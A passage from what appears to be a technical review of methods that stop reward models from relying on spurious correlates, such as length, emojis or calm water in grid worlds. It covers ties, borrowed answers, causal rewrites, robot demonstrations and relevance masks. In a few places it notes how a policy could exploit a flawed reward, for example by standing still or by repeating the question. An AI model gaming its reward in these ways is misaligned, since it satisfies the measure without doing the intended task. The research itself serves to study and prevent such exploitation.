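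These results show a more robust reward model, but the loss does not justify the labels "causal" and "non-causal". It trains C to predict preferences compactly and N not to predict them, but a good spurious correlate also predicts preferences. In the box data, the adversary could predict preferences from redness as easily as from size, so training would push both out of N. The reward is not computed from N, so removing redness from N does not remove it from the reward. The limit on C might remove one of the two, but C would keep whichever was easier to encode.

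The planted phrase is another example. If it was added to each answer independently, then among training pairs where only one answer had it, that answer was preferred 94% of the time. A model that minimised the preference loss would use the phrase, and the method's own criterion would put the phrase in C. The factored model must have resisted it for some other reason. Removing the adversary lowered accuracy on this test by 3.3 points, and removing both KL terms lowered it by 24.6 points, so the limits on information seem to matter most. But limiting information can also remove a cause. InfoRM, a similar method that compresses the features without splitting them, lowered its score for only 29.1% of the solutions whose final answer had been changed to a wrong one.

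An appendix contains a proof that the causal part can be recovered, up to a reversible transformation. The theorem assumes that there are several environments, that only the spurious factors change between them, and that the learned causal part, C, has the same distribution in all of them. As in invariant risk minimisation, variation between environments makes the causes identifiable. But the training procedure uses one dataset without environment labels, and no term in the loss enforces the theorem's condition on C. The researchers acknowledge that recovering true causes from purely observational preference data remains an open problem.

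### Using the prompt to identify what matters

Lu and colleagues divide what shapes a response into the prompt's intent and "artifacts" such as verbosity or flattery. They explicitly make a different assumption, that the artifacts are statistically independent of the prompt. If so, anything in a response that helps predict its prompt must reflect the intent.

They collected 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different language models. A sparse autoencoder turned each response into a list of features u, and a linear decoder learned to predict the prompt's embedding x from u. The decoder's error on a response,

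s = ‖Lu + b − x‖²,

where L and b are the decoder's learned weights, measures how far the response has strayed from the prompt. Using several responses to each prompt should help because they share its intent but differ in style. The evidence supports this. When the decoder had to distinguish people's preferred responses from rewrites that were longer or more flattering, it gave the original the lower error 87.7% of the time. A decoder trained on 80,000 prompts with one response each managed 83.3%.

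The researchers then froze the decoder and changed the reward model's loss to

−average of log σ(r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected) + k · (s(preferred) − s(rejected))),

where k sets the strength. Compared with ordinary training, the best-fitting reward is lower by k · s, so it penalises responses that do not fit their prompt. On 70,000 comparisons, this raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. A 2-billion-parameter model improved from 72.5% to 74.5%, but a rival method based on extra comparisons reached 75.5%.

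A more specific test paired a long on-topic answer with a long answer that drifted off topic. The larger model chose the on-topic answer 64.2% of the time, up from 50.0% with ordinary training. When the researchers used the reward model to select the best of eight answers, the length-adjusted win rate rose only from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the unadjusted rate did not change. They did not train a policy on the reward.

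The decoder's error does not separate good answers from bad ones. The response people preferred had a lower error than the rejected one in only 48.7% of pairs. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the decoder adds information that the labels lack. It also means that people care about more than whether a response fits the prompt. A false answer can be perfectly on topic, as the researchers note, and a refusal looks off topic even when refusing is right. For this reason, they switch off the extra term for the most extreme pairs, but accuracy on safety questions still fell, from 89.7% to 88.2% for the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% for the smaller one.

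The independence assumption is also doubtful. A request for instructions tends to produce a numbered list, and a request for an essay produces a long answer. If all the language models that supplied responses share these tendencies, they do not average out, and the decoder can use them to predict the prompt. It would then treat a numbered list as part of the intent, whether or not readers wanted one. An answer that only repeated the question might also get a low error, and a policy could learn to exploit this.

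### When the user's aim is hidden

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point to another difficulty in identifying which properties of a response cause the preference. People differ in what they want, and they also choose their own prompts. In typical data collection, a user types a request and picks one of two responses. The user's aim influences both the request and the choice, so it is a confounder and can create a misleading association between them.

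They treat preference learning as predicting what a person would choose if somebody changed the responses, and draw on the conditions that researchers use to estimate the effects of medical treatments. One condition, described in the first section, is that every combination of relevant properties must have some chance of appearing. Another is that no unrecorded factor may influence both what people are asked to compare and what they choose. Ordinary preference data can easily violate both.

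The case study uses Anthropic's "helpful" and "harmless" comparison sets, which differ both in the type of prompt and in the aim by which people judged the responses. A parameter ρ controls how closely prompt type and aim match. At ρ = 1, the original dataset, each prompt type occurs with only one aim, and at ρ = 0.5, prompt type is independent of aim. If ρ is the chance of a match and both aims are equally common, each of the two mismatched combinations makes up 5% of the data at ρ = 0.9.

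At ρ = 1, giving the reward model the user's aim as an input does not solve the problem. Suppose the model learns that people prefer cautious answers when the prompt is provocative and the aim is harmlessness. It has no evidence about a toxicology teacher who asks an alarming question and wants a helpful answer. The preference for caution could be due to the prompt, the aim or both, and all three explanations would fit the data equally well. Selecting inputs would not help either, because the prompt and the aim both affect which answer people prefer, and the model needs to learn how they combine.

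The simplest model in the study receives the aim as an extra input. The proposed alternative adds an adversary during training to regularise its learned features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar find that designs inspired by causal inference can make reward models more robust, but they also argue for targeted interventions during data collection, because observational data have limits that no model design removes. At ρ = 1, for example, the data lack the comparisons needed to identify the toxicology teacher's preference. An adversary can change the model's prediction for such a user, but it cannot supply those comparisons.

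### Instrumental variables

Economists often face hidden confounders and sometimes avoid them with an instrumental variable. Suppose a company wants to know how price affects sales, but it raises prices when demand is high. High prices then go with high sales, although raising the price reduces them. *Dual Instrumental Method for Confounded Kernelized Bandits* (2022) gives the cost of fuel as an example of an instrument, since it influences sales only through the price. If Z is the instrument, D the cause of interest and Y the outcome, then in the simplest linear case

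effect of D on Y = Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, D).

The instrument must change D, or the denominator is zero. For sequential decisions, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) also requires the instrument to be independent of the hidden confounders and to have no direct effect on rewards or later states.

In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) proposes the same approach for reward models. D is the quality of a response, Y is people's preference, and the proposed instrument Z is a randomly assigned template that fixes a response's format independently of its content. The paper reports no experiment, and the template does not seem to meet the conditions for an instrument. If it leaves the content alone, it barely changes the content's quality, so Cov(Z, D) is close to zero. If people like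 some formats more than others, the template also affects their choices directly. Random templates would be a good way to answer a different, easier question, which is how much format itself sways people.

A better instrument for quality would change an answer's content without changing its style. For example, a developer could randomly choose which answers are written with access to a reference book. Suppose access raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 80%, and the share that people prefer to a fixed alternative from 50% to 65%. The estimated effect of making an answer correct is then 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5, a rise of 50 percentage points in its chance of being preferred. But if the book also makes answers longer and people like long answers, part of the 0.15 comes from length and the estimate is too high.

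*Aligning as Debiasing* (Xia et al., 2024) uses the reward model as an instrumental variable to reduce bias in a language model. This does not correct the reward model, and a reward model with a spurious preference would be poorly suited to removing bias. A valid instrument for correcting the reward model requires control over how the responses are produced, and a developer with that much control could also vary the suspected correlate directly.

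## Does changing the comparisons break the correlation?

When people compare a large blue box with a small red one, or two large boxes of different colours, they supply the evidence that the original comparisons lack. Adding such pairs changes the training data but not the inputs or the network. Developers can do this by pairing equally good options, building new pairs from existing answers, choosing more informative questions, or letting a person rearrange the scene around a robot.

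### Why random labels on ties help

A tie is a pair of responses that are equally good but differ in spurious features, such as a large red box and a large blue one. In the method of Moya and colleagues, the developer tosses a coin to pick the winner, then adds the pair to the training data as an ordinary comparison, without changing the loss function.

Because of the shape of the loss, random labels shrink the score gap between the two boxes on average. Suppose a reward model scores the red box 2 points above the blue one, which implies an 88% chance that people prefer red. If the coin flip favours red, the pair pushes the gap up with a force of 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. If it favours blue, the pair pushes the gap down with a force of 0.88. The average downward force is (0.88 − 0.12) / 2 = 0.38, and it disappears only when the gap is zero. The boxes are equally large, so size contributes nothing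 to the gap, and the force acts only on the weight for colour.

The earlier linear analysis gives the same result. Random labels make the average feature difference zero, so ties add nothing to μ, and they add to Σ only where it describes spurious features. If ordinary pairs are a share α of the data and ties are the rest, training comes to rest where

[Σ + ((1 − α)/α) · Σ_tie] θ = (2/β) μ.

The extra term works like a ridge penalty on the spurious weights alone. Bombari and Mondelli showed that an ordinary ridge penalty, which applies to every weight, can increase reliance on a correlate.

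If the spurious features vary equally and independently of one another, the formula limits how much spurious weight remains:

remaining share ≤ αλ₀ / (αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²),

where λ₀ is the mean square of each spurious difference in ordinary pairs and σ² is the same quantity in ties. With 75% ordinary pairs and σ² five times as large as λ₀, the limit is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 5) = 0.375, so at most 37.5% of the spurious weight remains. With one causal and one spurious feature, exactly 37.5% remains if the two are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9, only about 10% remains.

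As the share of ties grows, the reward model approaches the one it would have learned without the correlate. Ties can therefore help even when the causal input is noisy, a case in which more data of the same kind did not help. In the earlier illustration with a noisy reading of x and a correlate s, adding ties that change only s, in the proportions above, raises the weight on the reading of x from 0.28 to 0.58 and lowers the weight on s from 0.65 to 0.14. With the ties added, the model ranks 76% of pairs correctly when the correlation is reversed, up from 27%, but 83% when the correlation holds, down from 88%.

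### Ties in the hotel task

Moya and colleagues tested ties on the hotel task, using DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter language model on 5,000 ordinary pairs. To build a tie, they took two hotels of nearly equal utility, gave one the most attractive value for every spurious field and the other the least attractive, and picked the winner at random. They also tried low-contrast ties, in which the spurious fields followed the small difference in utility. Ties made up 30% of the training mix in both versions.

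| Training data | Accuracy, training correlation | Accuracy, correlation removed | Accuracy, correlation reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The models with ties trained on more pairs in total, which could explain some of their advantage over the first model but can't explain the 10-point difference between the two kinds of tie in the last column. In a separate set of runs, making ties 10% of the data raised accuracy under the reversed correlation by 11.4 points, about half of the 22.3-point gain from making them 50%.

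In the simulated neural-network experiment, making ties a quarter of the data raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from about 25% to about 70%.

### Choosing the most useful ties

A tie has no effect if the reward model already gives both responses the same score, so a random batch of ties wastes some of the training. In their later work on selective tie learning, Moya and colleagues calculate how much each candidate tie should reduce reliance on spurious features. They multiply the strength of the tie's push, which is proportional to tanh(m/2) for a score gap of m, by a factor that measures whether the push leads to less reliance once the remaining weights have readjusted. Some ties increase reliance instead.

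The calculation requires gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature, which take a lot of compute for a language model. A simpler rule is to train a model on the ordinary pairs, have it score both responses in every candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest gaps between the two scores. If the spurious differences follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as in the ordinary pairs, the expected benefit of a tie with gap m is proportional to m · tanh(m/2). A tie with a gap of 2 then has about 12 times the expected benefit of one with a gap of 0.5.

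They tested the rule on a harder version of the hotel task, where training on ordinary pairs alone gave 30.5% accuracy when the correlation was reversed. They also built a task from pairs of safe and unsafe answers, in which the safe answer always wins. They inserted small blue diamond emojis into the answers, usually more into the safe one. Each tie paired a safe answer containing diamonds with the same answer without them. The table shows accuracy after the correlation reverses, for ties taken from a pool of 2,000.

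| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest gaps | All 2,000 ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |

A model that has learned to give lower rewards for more diamonds would also do well when the correlation is reversed. The researchers therefore ran another test in which the number of diamonds was unrelated to safety. Accuracy on that test was 71.1% without ties, 77.5% with 500 random ties and 81.3% with the 500 selected ones, so the ties had reduced the model's reliance on the number of diamonds, not just reversed its direction.

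The emoji task also shows the drop in accuracy that the noisy-input calculation predicts. On pairs with the training correlation, ties lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6%.

On the hotel task, adding ties and continuing to train a biased reward model corrected the bias less well than starting again from the original language model. With all 2,000 ties, accuracy under the reversed correlation was 80.2% after continued training and 95.3% after fresh training. Continued training made the model more accurate but no less sensitive to the spurious fields. The average squared score gap on held-out ties was 27.4 before any ties were added, 32.8 after continued training and 0.5 after fresh training.

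### Can people recognise a tie?

In the hotel experiments, a formula gives each hotel's utility, so it also determines whether two hotels are equally good. For real answers, a judge has to decide this, and can only call a tie when the two answers look equally good to that judge.

If a judge favours length, its errors in labelling ties are systematic. Suppose it values an answer at q + b · length, where q is the answer's true quality. It will call two answers equal when the longer one is worse by b for each extra unit of length. Training the reward model to score these pairs equally gives length b times the weight on quality, which pulls the model towards the judge's trade-off instead of towards ignoring length.

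The researchers accept that ties cannot take a reward model beyond the best judgement available, but argue that the judgement behind the ties can be better than the one behind the ordinary labels. Suppose careful inspection has a correlation of 0.95 with true quality, against 0.8 for the quick impressions in the earlier example. Training on ties between pairs that look equal on careful inspection but not at a glance will reduce the weight the reward model puts on superficial appeal. Nobody has yet tested this with human judges. Collecting such ties is a plausible use of a small budget for careful work, provided the careful judge doesn't share the hasty judge's bias.

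The researchers think a bias is most likely to decide the outcome when someone inspects two close answers to record which is slightly better, whereas a coin toss can't favour the longer answer. Developers can also look for pairs in which the better answer has less of the correlate. Each of these pairs reduces the reward model's reliance on the correlate more than a tie does, but the developer has to know which correlate to look for. Too many of them would also make the reward model penalise the correlate, while ties stop having this effect once the model no longer relies on it.

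### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, found a way to produce neutral pairs in bulk without naming a correlate or asking anyone to judge equality. They take a prompt with its preferred and rejected answers, and borrow the answer pairs of two other prompts chosen at random. The six answers form 15 possible pairs:

- One is the original comparison, and it keeps its human label.
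- Eight match an answer written for the prompt with a borrowed one. The answer written for the prompt wins, even if people had rejected it in the original comparison.
- Six contain only borrowed answers, neither of which addresses the prompt, so their label is a tie.

Suppose bold text appears in 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones, so it predicts the winner in the original pair. In the eight mixed pairs, preferred and rejected answers are equally common among both the winners and the losers, so bold text appears in half of each group and doesn't predict the winner. In the six ties, any score for bold text increases the loss. Only the original pair, one of 15, still rewards the model for favoring bold text. The same balancing happens to length, emojis and stock phrases, whether or not anyone suspected them of being spurious.

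The method raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Liu and colleagues then used DPO to train one policy with the ordinary reward model and another with the robust one. Using the robust model raised the policy's score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations scored out of 10, from 7.27 to 8.31, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.5% to 52.5%. These gains are large compared with the improvement in accuracy, which fits the earlier evidence that a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of the policy's performance. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the method effective.

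Liu and colleagues show that the labels on the new pairs don't depend on such artifacts. They present this as a proof that training on the enlarged dataset removes any causal effect of artifacts on the predicted preference, but that doesn't follow, because the original pairs are still in the dataset. If annotators rewarded bold text in those pairs, their labels still reflect that. A network that takes the prompt as input could favour bold text when both answers are on topic and give it no weight when neither is, and that rule would fit all 15 pairs.

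Borrowed answers can also teach a reward model to ignore qualities that matter, such as accuracy and grammar. Two answers to another question may differ in these as well as in layout, and the tie label trains the model to score them equally. Moya and colleagues point out that their theory does not cover these pairs, because a tie between answers with different content also affects the causal weights. The mixed pairs don't fix this, because a reward model can rank them correctly by checking only the topic.

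### Rewriting the attributes that matter

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) presents Crome, a method that adds two kinds of pairs to the original data. For a causal pair, Crome rewrites an answer to make one attribute, such as factual accuracy, better or worse, and labels the better version as preferred. These pairs are meant to make the reward model sensitive to the attributes that determine an answer's quality. For a neutral pair, Crome places two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, which is meant to teach the model to ignore spurious features.

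The causal pairs provide evidence about which features people value, which ties alone do not. With Crome, the developer also has to list the attributes that make an answer good instead of everything that might accompany a good answer, and the first list is usually shorter.

The method's weak point is that rewriting can change more than the intended attribute, which is why Reber and colleagues proposed comparing two rewrites. Correcting an error often adds words, and making an answer worse may remove some. If so, the better answer is the longer one whether the rewrite improved or worsened the original. The causal pairs then introduce a correlation between length and quality that the neutral pairs have to undo.

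### Finding the exceptions in existing data

Sometimes the data already contains exceptions to the correlation, but nobody has asked for preferences about them. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* studies this case in Confusing Minigrid, a set of six small grid worlds.

In three of the tasks, an agent walks to a goal square while holding a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops, and the reward model's input includes the state of the water. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water almost always means it has arrived. The state of the water is redundant in these recordings, but an optimised policy can calm the water by standing still anywhere. One of the three tasks adds moving obstacles that sometimes force the agent to stop early, so its recordings happen to include calm water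 away from the goal. Another adds lava that the agent has to avoid.

Each of the other three tasks has a correlation that holds in about 90% of training cases and disappears in testing. In one task, the goal is usually in the same place during training. In another, the correct door is usually in the upper wall, and in the third, the key the agent must fetch is usually yellow.

The proposed algorithm, IMPEC, can ask a fixed number of questions. It first picks the recording whose rank would give the most information about the reward, using a network that represents uncertainty as a distribution over its weights. It then asks a person to compare this recording with others until it finds the recording's place in a ranked list, where recordings of equal value share a place. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, the algorithm infers that A ranks above C without asking, so each placement yields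 many comparisons. Placing a recording among 30 ranked ones takes about five questions and gives up to 30 comparisons.

The table shows the true return, averaged over five runs, of policies trained by reinforcement learning on the learned rewards. Both methods had the same budget of 300 or 600 questions, depending on the task. The p-value is the probability of an advantage at least this large if IMPEC were no better.

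| Task | Ordinary comparisons | IMPEC | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water glass, empty room | 12.9 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
| Water glass, moving obstacles | 7.2 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| Water glass, lava | 8.7 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| Lava, usual goal position | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetching a key | 10.6 | 11.5 | 0.26 |
| Going to a door | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

IMPEC had a higher average than ordinary comparisons in every task, but only one difference was statistically significant at the 0.05 level. In a further comparison with 25 runs each, IMPEC failed twice and ordinary training failed six times (p = 0.082). On the lava task, ordinary training became as consistent as IMPEC when given 1,500 comparisons, five times the 300 questions IMPEC used.

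Choosing informative pairs without building the ranked list gave no clear improvement, and also failed in six of 25 runs. This may be because a network's uncertainty is a poor detector of spurious correlates. If every plausible version of the reward model has learned that calm water is good, they all give similar scores to a recording in which the agent stops in the wrong place, so the algorithm does not select it for comparison. No choice of pairs can help if the recordings contain no exception to the correlation, as with the boxes.

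### Asking about features that demonstrations neglect

A robot that learns from demonstrations can request new demonstrations instead of comparisons. *Robots That Know What to Ask* describes a person guiding a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and moves the arm past a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to pay attention to it.

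The paper models the probability of a demonstration τ as

P(τ) ∝ exp(sum over features i of β_i · θ_i · φ_i(τ)),

where φ_i is the amount of feature i in the demonstration, θ_i is how much the person cares about it, and β_i is how consistently the person attends to it. Only the product of β_i and θ_i affects the demonstrations, so a neglected feature looks the same as an unimportant one.

The method uses variance to find neglected features. People who attend to a feature tend to keep it within a narrow range, so a feature that varies widely between demonstrations is a candidate. How much variation counts as wide depends on the feature, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who do and don't attend to each one, and compare the observed variance with both. The robot then names the most probable candidates in a sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop",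 and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns the reward, it relies on the new demonstrations mainly for the named features and on the old ones for the rest.

In simulation, the robot generally recovered the true reward with fewer new demonstrations when it made these targeted requests than when it asked about random features. Results were more mixed in a study with 12 people and a physical arm, where the robot either named the neglected feature, showed the motion it had learned, or asked for demonstrations without guidance. Naming the feature improved the normalised true reward by 0.021, while the other two conditions lowered it by 0.016 and 0.018.

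Much of that difference comes from the learning algorithm, which applied special weights to the demonstrations only when the robot had named a feature. Without those weights, the demonstrations in that condition also lowered the reward, by 0.017. When all three conditions used the weights, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The explanation may still be necessary, because unless the robot directs someone's attention, it has no good reason to assume where that attention went. People who only watched the robot's motion often misidentified the neglected feature. However, the robot in the study always named the right feature, so the study did not test the variance method with real demonstrators.

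The method is designed to find causal features that got too little weight, not spurious correlates that got too much. Suppose a demonstrator always picks large red boxes. Colour then varies as little as size, so both look deliberate under the variance test and the robot never asks about colour. A language model that filters the feature list beforehand might remove colour, but it would do so based on general knowledge, not the demonstrations.

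### Moving the objects instead of the robot

Corrections to a robot's motion have the same problem as the box comparisons, because each one changes many things at once. If a person drags an arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the edge of the table, follows a longer path and changes posture. Any of these could be the reason for the correction. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes that the robot repeat the same motion while the person moves the objects until the motion becomes acceptable. The path, speed and posture stay the same, so none of them can explain the improvement.

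The FERRET system learns from feature traces, sequences that run from a state where some feature is strong to one where it is weak. In the most relevant test, a cup sits beside the laptop. The robot should avoid the laptop, but the cup doesn't matter. Moving the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from the cup, and every model that learned from such traces heavily penalized the whole area around both objects. Moving only the laptop breaks the correlation, because the penalty falls while the cup stays where it was relative to the robot's path.

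Even with the better data from these edits, only one of the four models, the one the researchers call relational, learned something close to the true cost. For each object, its input gives the position of the arm's tip relative to that object, the distance to the object's centre and outline, and the object's type. One small network scores every object separately, and the model combines the scores. In these inputs, moving the laptop 20 centimetres to the left is equivalent to moving the arm 20 centimetres to the right. Editing the scene therefore provides the same kind of evidence as moving the arm, and the object's type identifies whether that evidence concerns a laptop or a cup.

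FERL, the earlier method that introduced feature traces, takes the robot's state and the objects' coordinates as one list, and it could not associate the cost with the laptop. Two other models received a graph of the scene and had to learn which relations mattered. They also used relative positions, but between the objects as well as between each object and the arm, and they spread the cost over too wide an area. Relative positions alone were evidently not enough. The relational model had an advantage because the researchers had already restricted it to the relations that mattered, much as the "scratched" variable gave the scratching robot's reward model the answer directly.

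The graph models did better when the cost depended on an object's attributes. In another test, the arm had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. Ngui and colleagues added traces with a closed cup in which every state should receive the same value, similar to ties in comparisons. The graph models then had almost no error for the closed cup, while FERL, which doesn't receive the attribute as an input, learned the same cost for both cups.

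The researchers generated all the traces themselves and have not run a user study. They knew that the laptop was the reason, and moved only the laptop. Someone tidying a desk might move the laptop and the cup together, which would again make it unclear which one was the reason.

### What each change requires

| Change | What the developer must know or have | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ties made by editing | The correlate, and an edit that changes it without changing quality | More training pairs, and usually training again from the start |
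| Ties judged by people | Judges who can recognise equal quality | Careful human judgement |
| Answers borrowed from other prompts | Only which answers belong to which prompt | Up to 14 extra training pairs for each original one |
| Answers rewritten by attribute | The attributes that make an answer good | Rewriting answers and checking the results |
| Ranked recordings | Recordings that already contain exceptions | Human answers, with repeated training between questions |
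| Questions about neglected features | A list of candidate features and a way to simulate demonstrators | New demonstrations |
| Edits to the scene | The objects' types and attributes, and inputs that relate each object to the robot | A person's time, and a robot that can safely repeat a bad motion |

No study has compared these approaches on the same task, so the choice depends mainly on what the developer knows. When the correlate is known and easy to edit, as with emojis, ties need no new human labels, and selecting them by score gap limits the extra training. When the correlate is unknown and the task involves text, borrowed answers take the least work, but they leave any bias in the original labels in place. For a robot, the developer can move one object to create an exception to the correlation, which watching the arm would never provide.

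There is less evidence about behaviour than about accuracy. The grid-world study is the only one of these methods' own experiments that trained policies by reinforcement learning on the learned reward, and a small remaining weight on a correlate can do the most damage in that kind of training.

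## Does it help when people say what is relevant?

Someone who picks the large red box over the small blue one can usually explain that they chose it because the toys have to fit. Researchers have tried to collect such explanations through extra questions, instructions and short written reasons.

### Asking which feature mattered

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, had people compare two simulated drives and then name the feature most responsible for their choice. The reward depended on seven features, such as speed and distance to other cars. They model the answer as

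P(feature f) = exp(β · θ_f · |ΔΦ_f|) / sum over features i of exp(β · θ_i · |ΔΦ_i|),

where ΔΦ_f is the difference between the drives in feature f, θ_f is the feature's weight in the reward, and β measures how reliably people answer.

Comparisons could not separate the three reward models for boxes, which had weights on size and redness of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, and 0 and 2. With β = 1, the formula gives an 88%, 50% and 12% chance, respectively, that people name size as the reason. A few answers to the extra question are therefore enough to tell the models apart.

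Ten students answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with the feature question. The researchers learned a reward from each set, and the students then compared the resulting cars in ten new situations. They chose the car trained with the feature question 74% of the time. In simulation, letting people answer "I don't know" improved the learned reward. However, the method requires a list of features that people can understand.

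### Teaching features before the reward

A robot can also learn a feature that is missing from its list. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced FERL, in which a person teaches the robot the feature through feature traces. For example, to teach closeness to a laptop, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away. The feature's value should fall at every step, so any two states in the trace can be ordered, and a trace of average length, 31 states, gives 465 ordered pairs. The robot fits a network to these pairs, then uses demonstrations or corrections to learn how much the feature matters.

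Redundant inputs cause trouble even when people say what is relevant. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) describe the full state of a robot arm and its surroundings with 97 numbers, but the joint angles and the objects' positions determine all the rest. Networks that received all 97 often learned spurious correlations. With only 36 numbers, the problem still affected two of the six features when the network received positions and orientations together.

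The researchers therefore trained one network on positions and another on orientations, using half the traces, and kept whichever did better on the other half. This picked the right inputs about 85% of the time, but made the feature worse when it picked the wrong ones. They suggest that the robot could ask the person which inputs matter.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds taught three features in a simulator. When the robot lacked only one feature, their traces produced better rewards than inverse reinforcement learning from an expert's demonstrations. When the robot had to build the whole reward from the features they taught, the traces had no reliable advantage. The comparison put the novices at a disadvantage, because they moved a simulated arm with a mouse while the expert guided a real one.

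People may not be able to name or demonstrate a feature at all. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, instead show them three robot motions and ask which two are most similar. A network φ turns each motion into an embedding, and training minimises

max(‖φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)‖² − ‖φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₃)‖² + α, 0),

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the similar motions, ξ₃ is the odd one out and α is a margin. A second term exchanges ξ₁ and ξ₂. If people treat picking up a large red box and a large blue box as the same thing, the two motions get similar embeddings. But if every clip shows either a large red box or a small blue one, the answers will be the same whether people are attending to size or to colour.

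In simulation, rewards built on these embeddings ranked new motions better than the alternatives. A randomly initialised network often did better than one pretrained on preference comparisons, and the researchers suspect that the pretrained network had learned spurious correlates from the comparisons. When ten people each judged 100 triplets, the benefit was statistically significant but much smaller than in simulation. Some participants struggled to judge similarity when two features changed at once.

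### Treating what people leave out as irrelevant

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) takes a person's silence about a feature as evidence that it doesn't matter. In the main task, people see two mushrooms that differ in six features, such as colour, shape and smell. They say which mushroom they prefer, which they prefer on each feature, and which features decided the choice. The method then swaps the values of the unmentioned features between the two mushrooms and keeps the original label.

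In the box example, the explanation "because it is larger" lets us swap the colors and add the missing comparison, in which a large blue box is preferred to a small red one. If the options differ in six features and someone mentions only one, swapping the other five in every possible combination creates 31 new pairs. The rewriting tests showed that features of text can seldom be swapped this cleanly.

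The reward models learned from fewer comparisons in simulation, especially when only one feature mattered. They also learned from fewer comparisons in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 converted descriptions written by real people into lists of relevant features. In a study with 36 participants, those who described the important features did not take significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms. Those who rated every feature without giving a description took longer and were more frustrated.

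However, Peng and colleagues gave each participant a reward function and taught them to calculate scores from it. Participants could report which features mattered because they had just learned the function, so the study did not test whether people know their own reasons.

### From an instruction to a relevance mask

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses a language model to infer from an ordinary instruction what is relevant. (This is not the Hwang whose team described the boxes.) A robot arm carries a coffee mug past a laptop and a person. The reward model receives 19 state variables: three for the position of the arm's tip, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table.

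Someone demonstrates a motion and gives an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop." GPT-4o reads the instruction and a description of the variables, and returns a relevance mask m with a 1 for each variable that matters and a 0 for each that doesn't. For this instruction, a correct mask keeps the positions of the arm's tip and the laptop. Training then adds a masking loss to the usual inverse reinforcement learning loss:

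L_mask = average over demonstrations of the sum over states s and inputs j of (1 − m_j) · |r(s^(j) | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

total loss = L_IRL + λ · L_mask.

Here ℓ is the instruction, and s^(j) is the state s with a random amount between 0 and 1 added to input j. The loss increases when changing a supposedly irrelevant input changes the reward. Tien and colleagues had improved their reaching robot by deleting irrelevant inputs by hand, but *Masked IRL* keeps every input and can use a different mask for each instruction.

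The simulated people in the experiments could seek, avoid or ignore each of five things: being close to the table, the laptop, the person or the person's face, and keeping the mug upright. This gives 242 possible preferences. The researchers compared the masking loss with a network that received the instruction as an extra input but had no mask, and with one that used hard masking, which sets every supposedly irrelevant input to zero.

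The network without a mask needed up to 4.7 times as much data to rank new motions as well as *Masked IRL* did. It received the same instruction but could still use irrelevant inputs to fit the demonstrations.

### Soft masks against deleted inputs

Hard masking worked well with perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's, and it fell further behind as the number of demonstrations grew. If a mask wrongly removes a relevant input, more data cannot restore it, as with the missing food variables in the feeding task. The masking loss remained useful with the same imperfect masks.

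If the reward is linear, adding ε to input j changes the reward by ε times the absolute value of that input's weight, and ε averages 1/2. At each state, the masking loss therefore equals half the sum of the absolute weights on the masked inputs. This is a lasso penalty, which can push a weight to exactly zero but leaves it nonzero if the input improves the fit enough. When size and redness match perfectly, even a tiny penalty on redness pushes its weight to zero, because moving all the weight to size doesn't worsen the fit.

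When the correlation is imperfect, the strength of the penalty matters. The table extends the earlier illustration, in which the reward equals x and s has a correlation of 0.9 with x. The model minimises half the mean squared error plus κ times the absolute weight on the masked input. In the middle column, the mask correctly covers s, and the model receives a noisy reading of x. In the last column, the mask wrongly covers x, which the model receives without noise.

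| Penalty κ | Correct mask: weights on noisy x and s | Wrong mask: weights on clean x and s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.28 and 0.65 | 1.00 and 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 and 0.43 | 0.47 and 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 and 0.22 | 0.00 and 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 and 0.00 | 0.00 and 0.90 |

Soft masking tolerates errors in the mask only while the penalty is moderate. A penalty of 0.3, which removes the correlate when the mask is right, also removes the cause when the mask is wrong, as deletion would. In the robot experiments, one network learned from 40 preferences together, so correct masks for some instructions may have compensated for errors in others.

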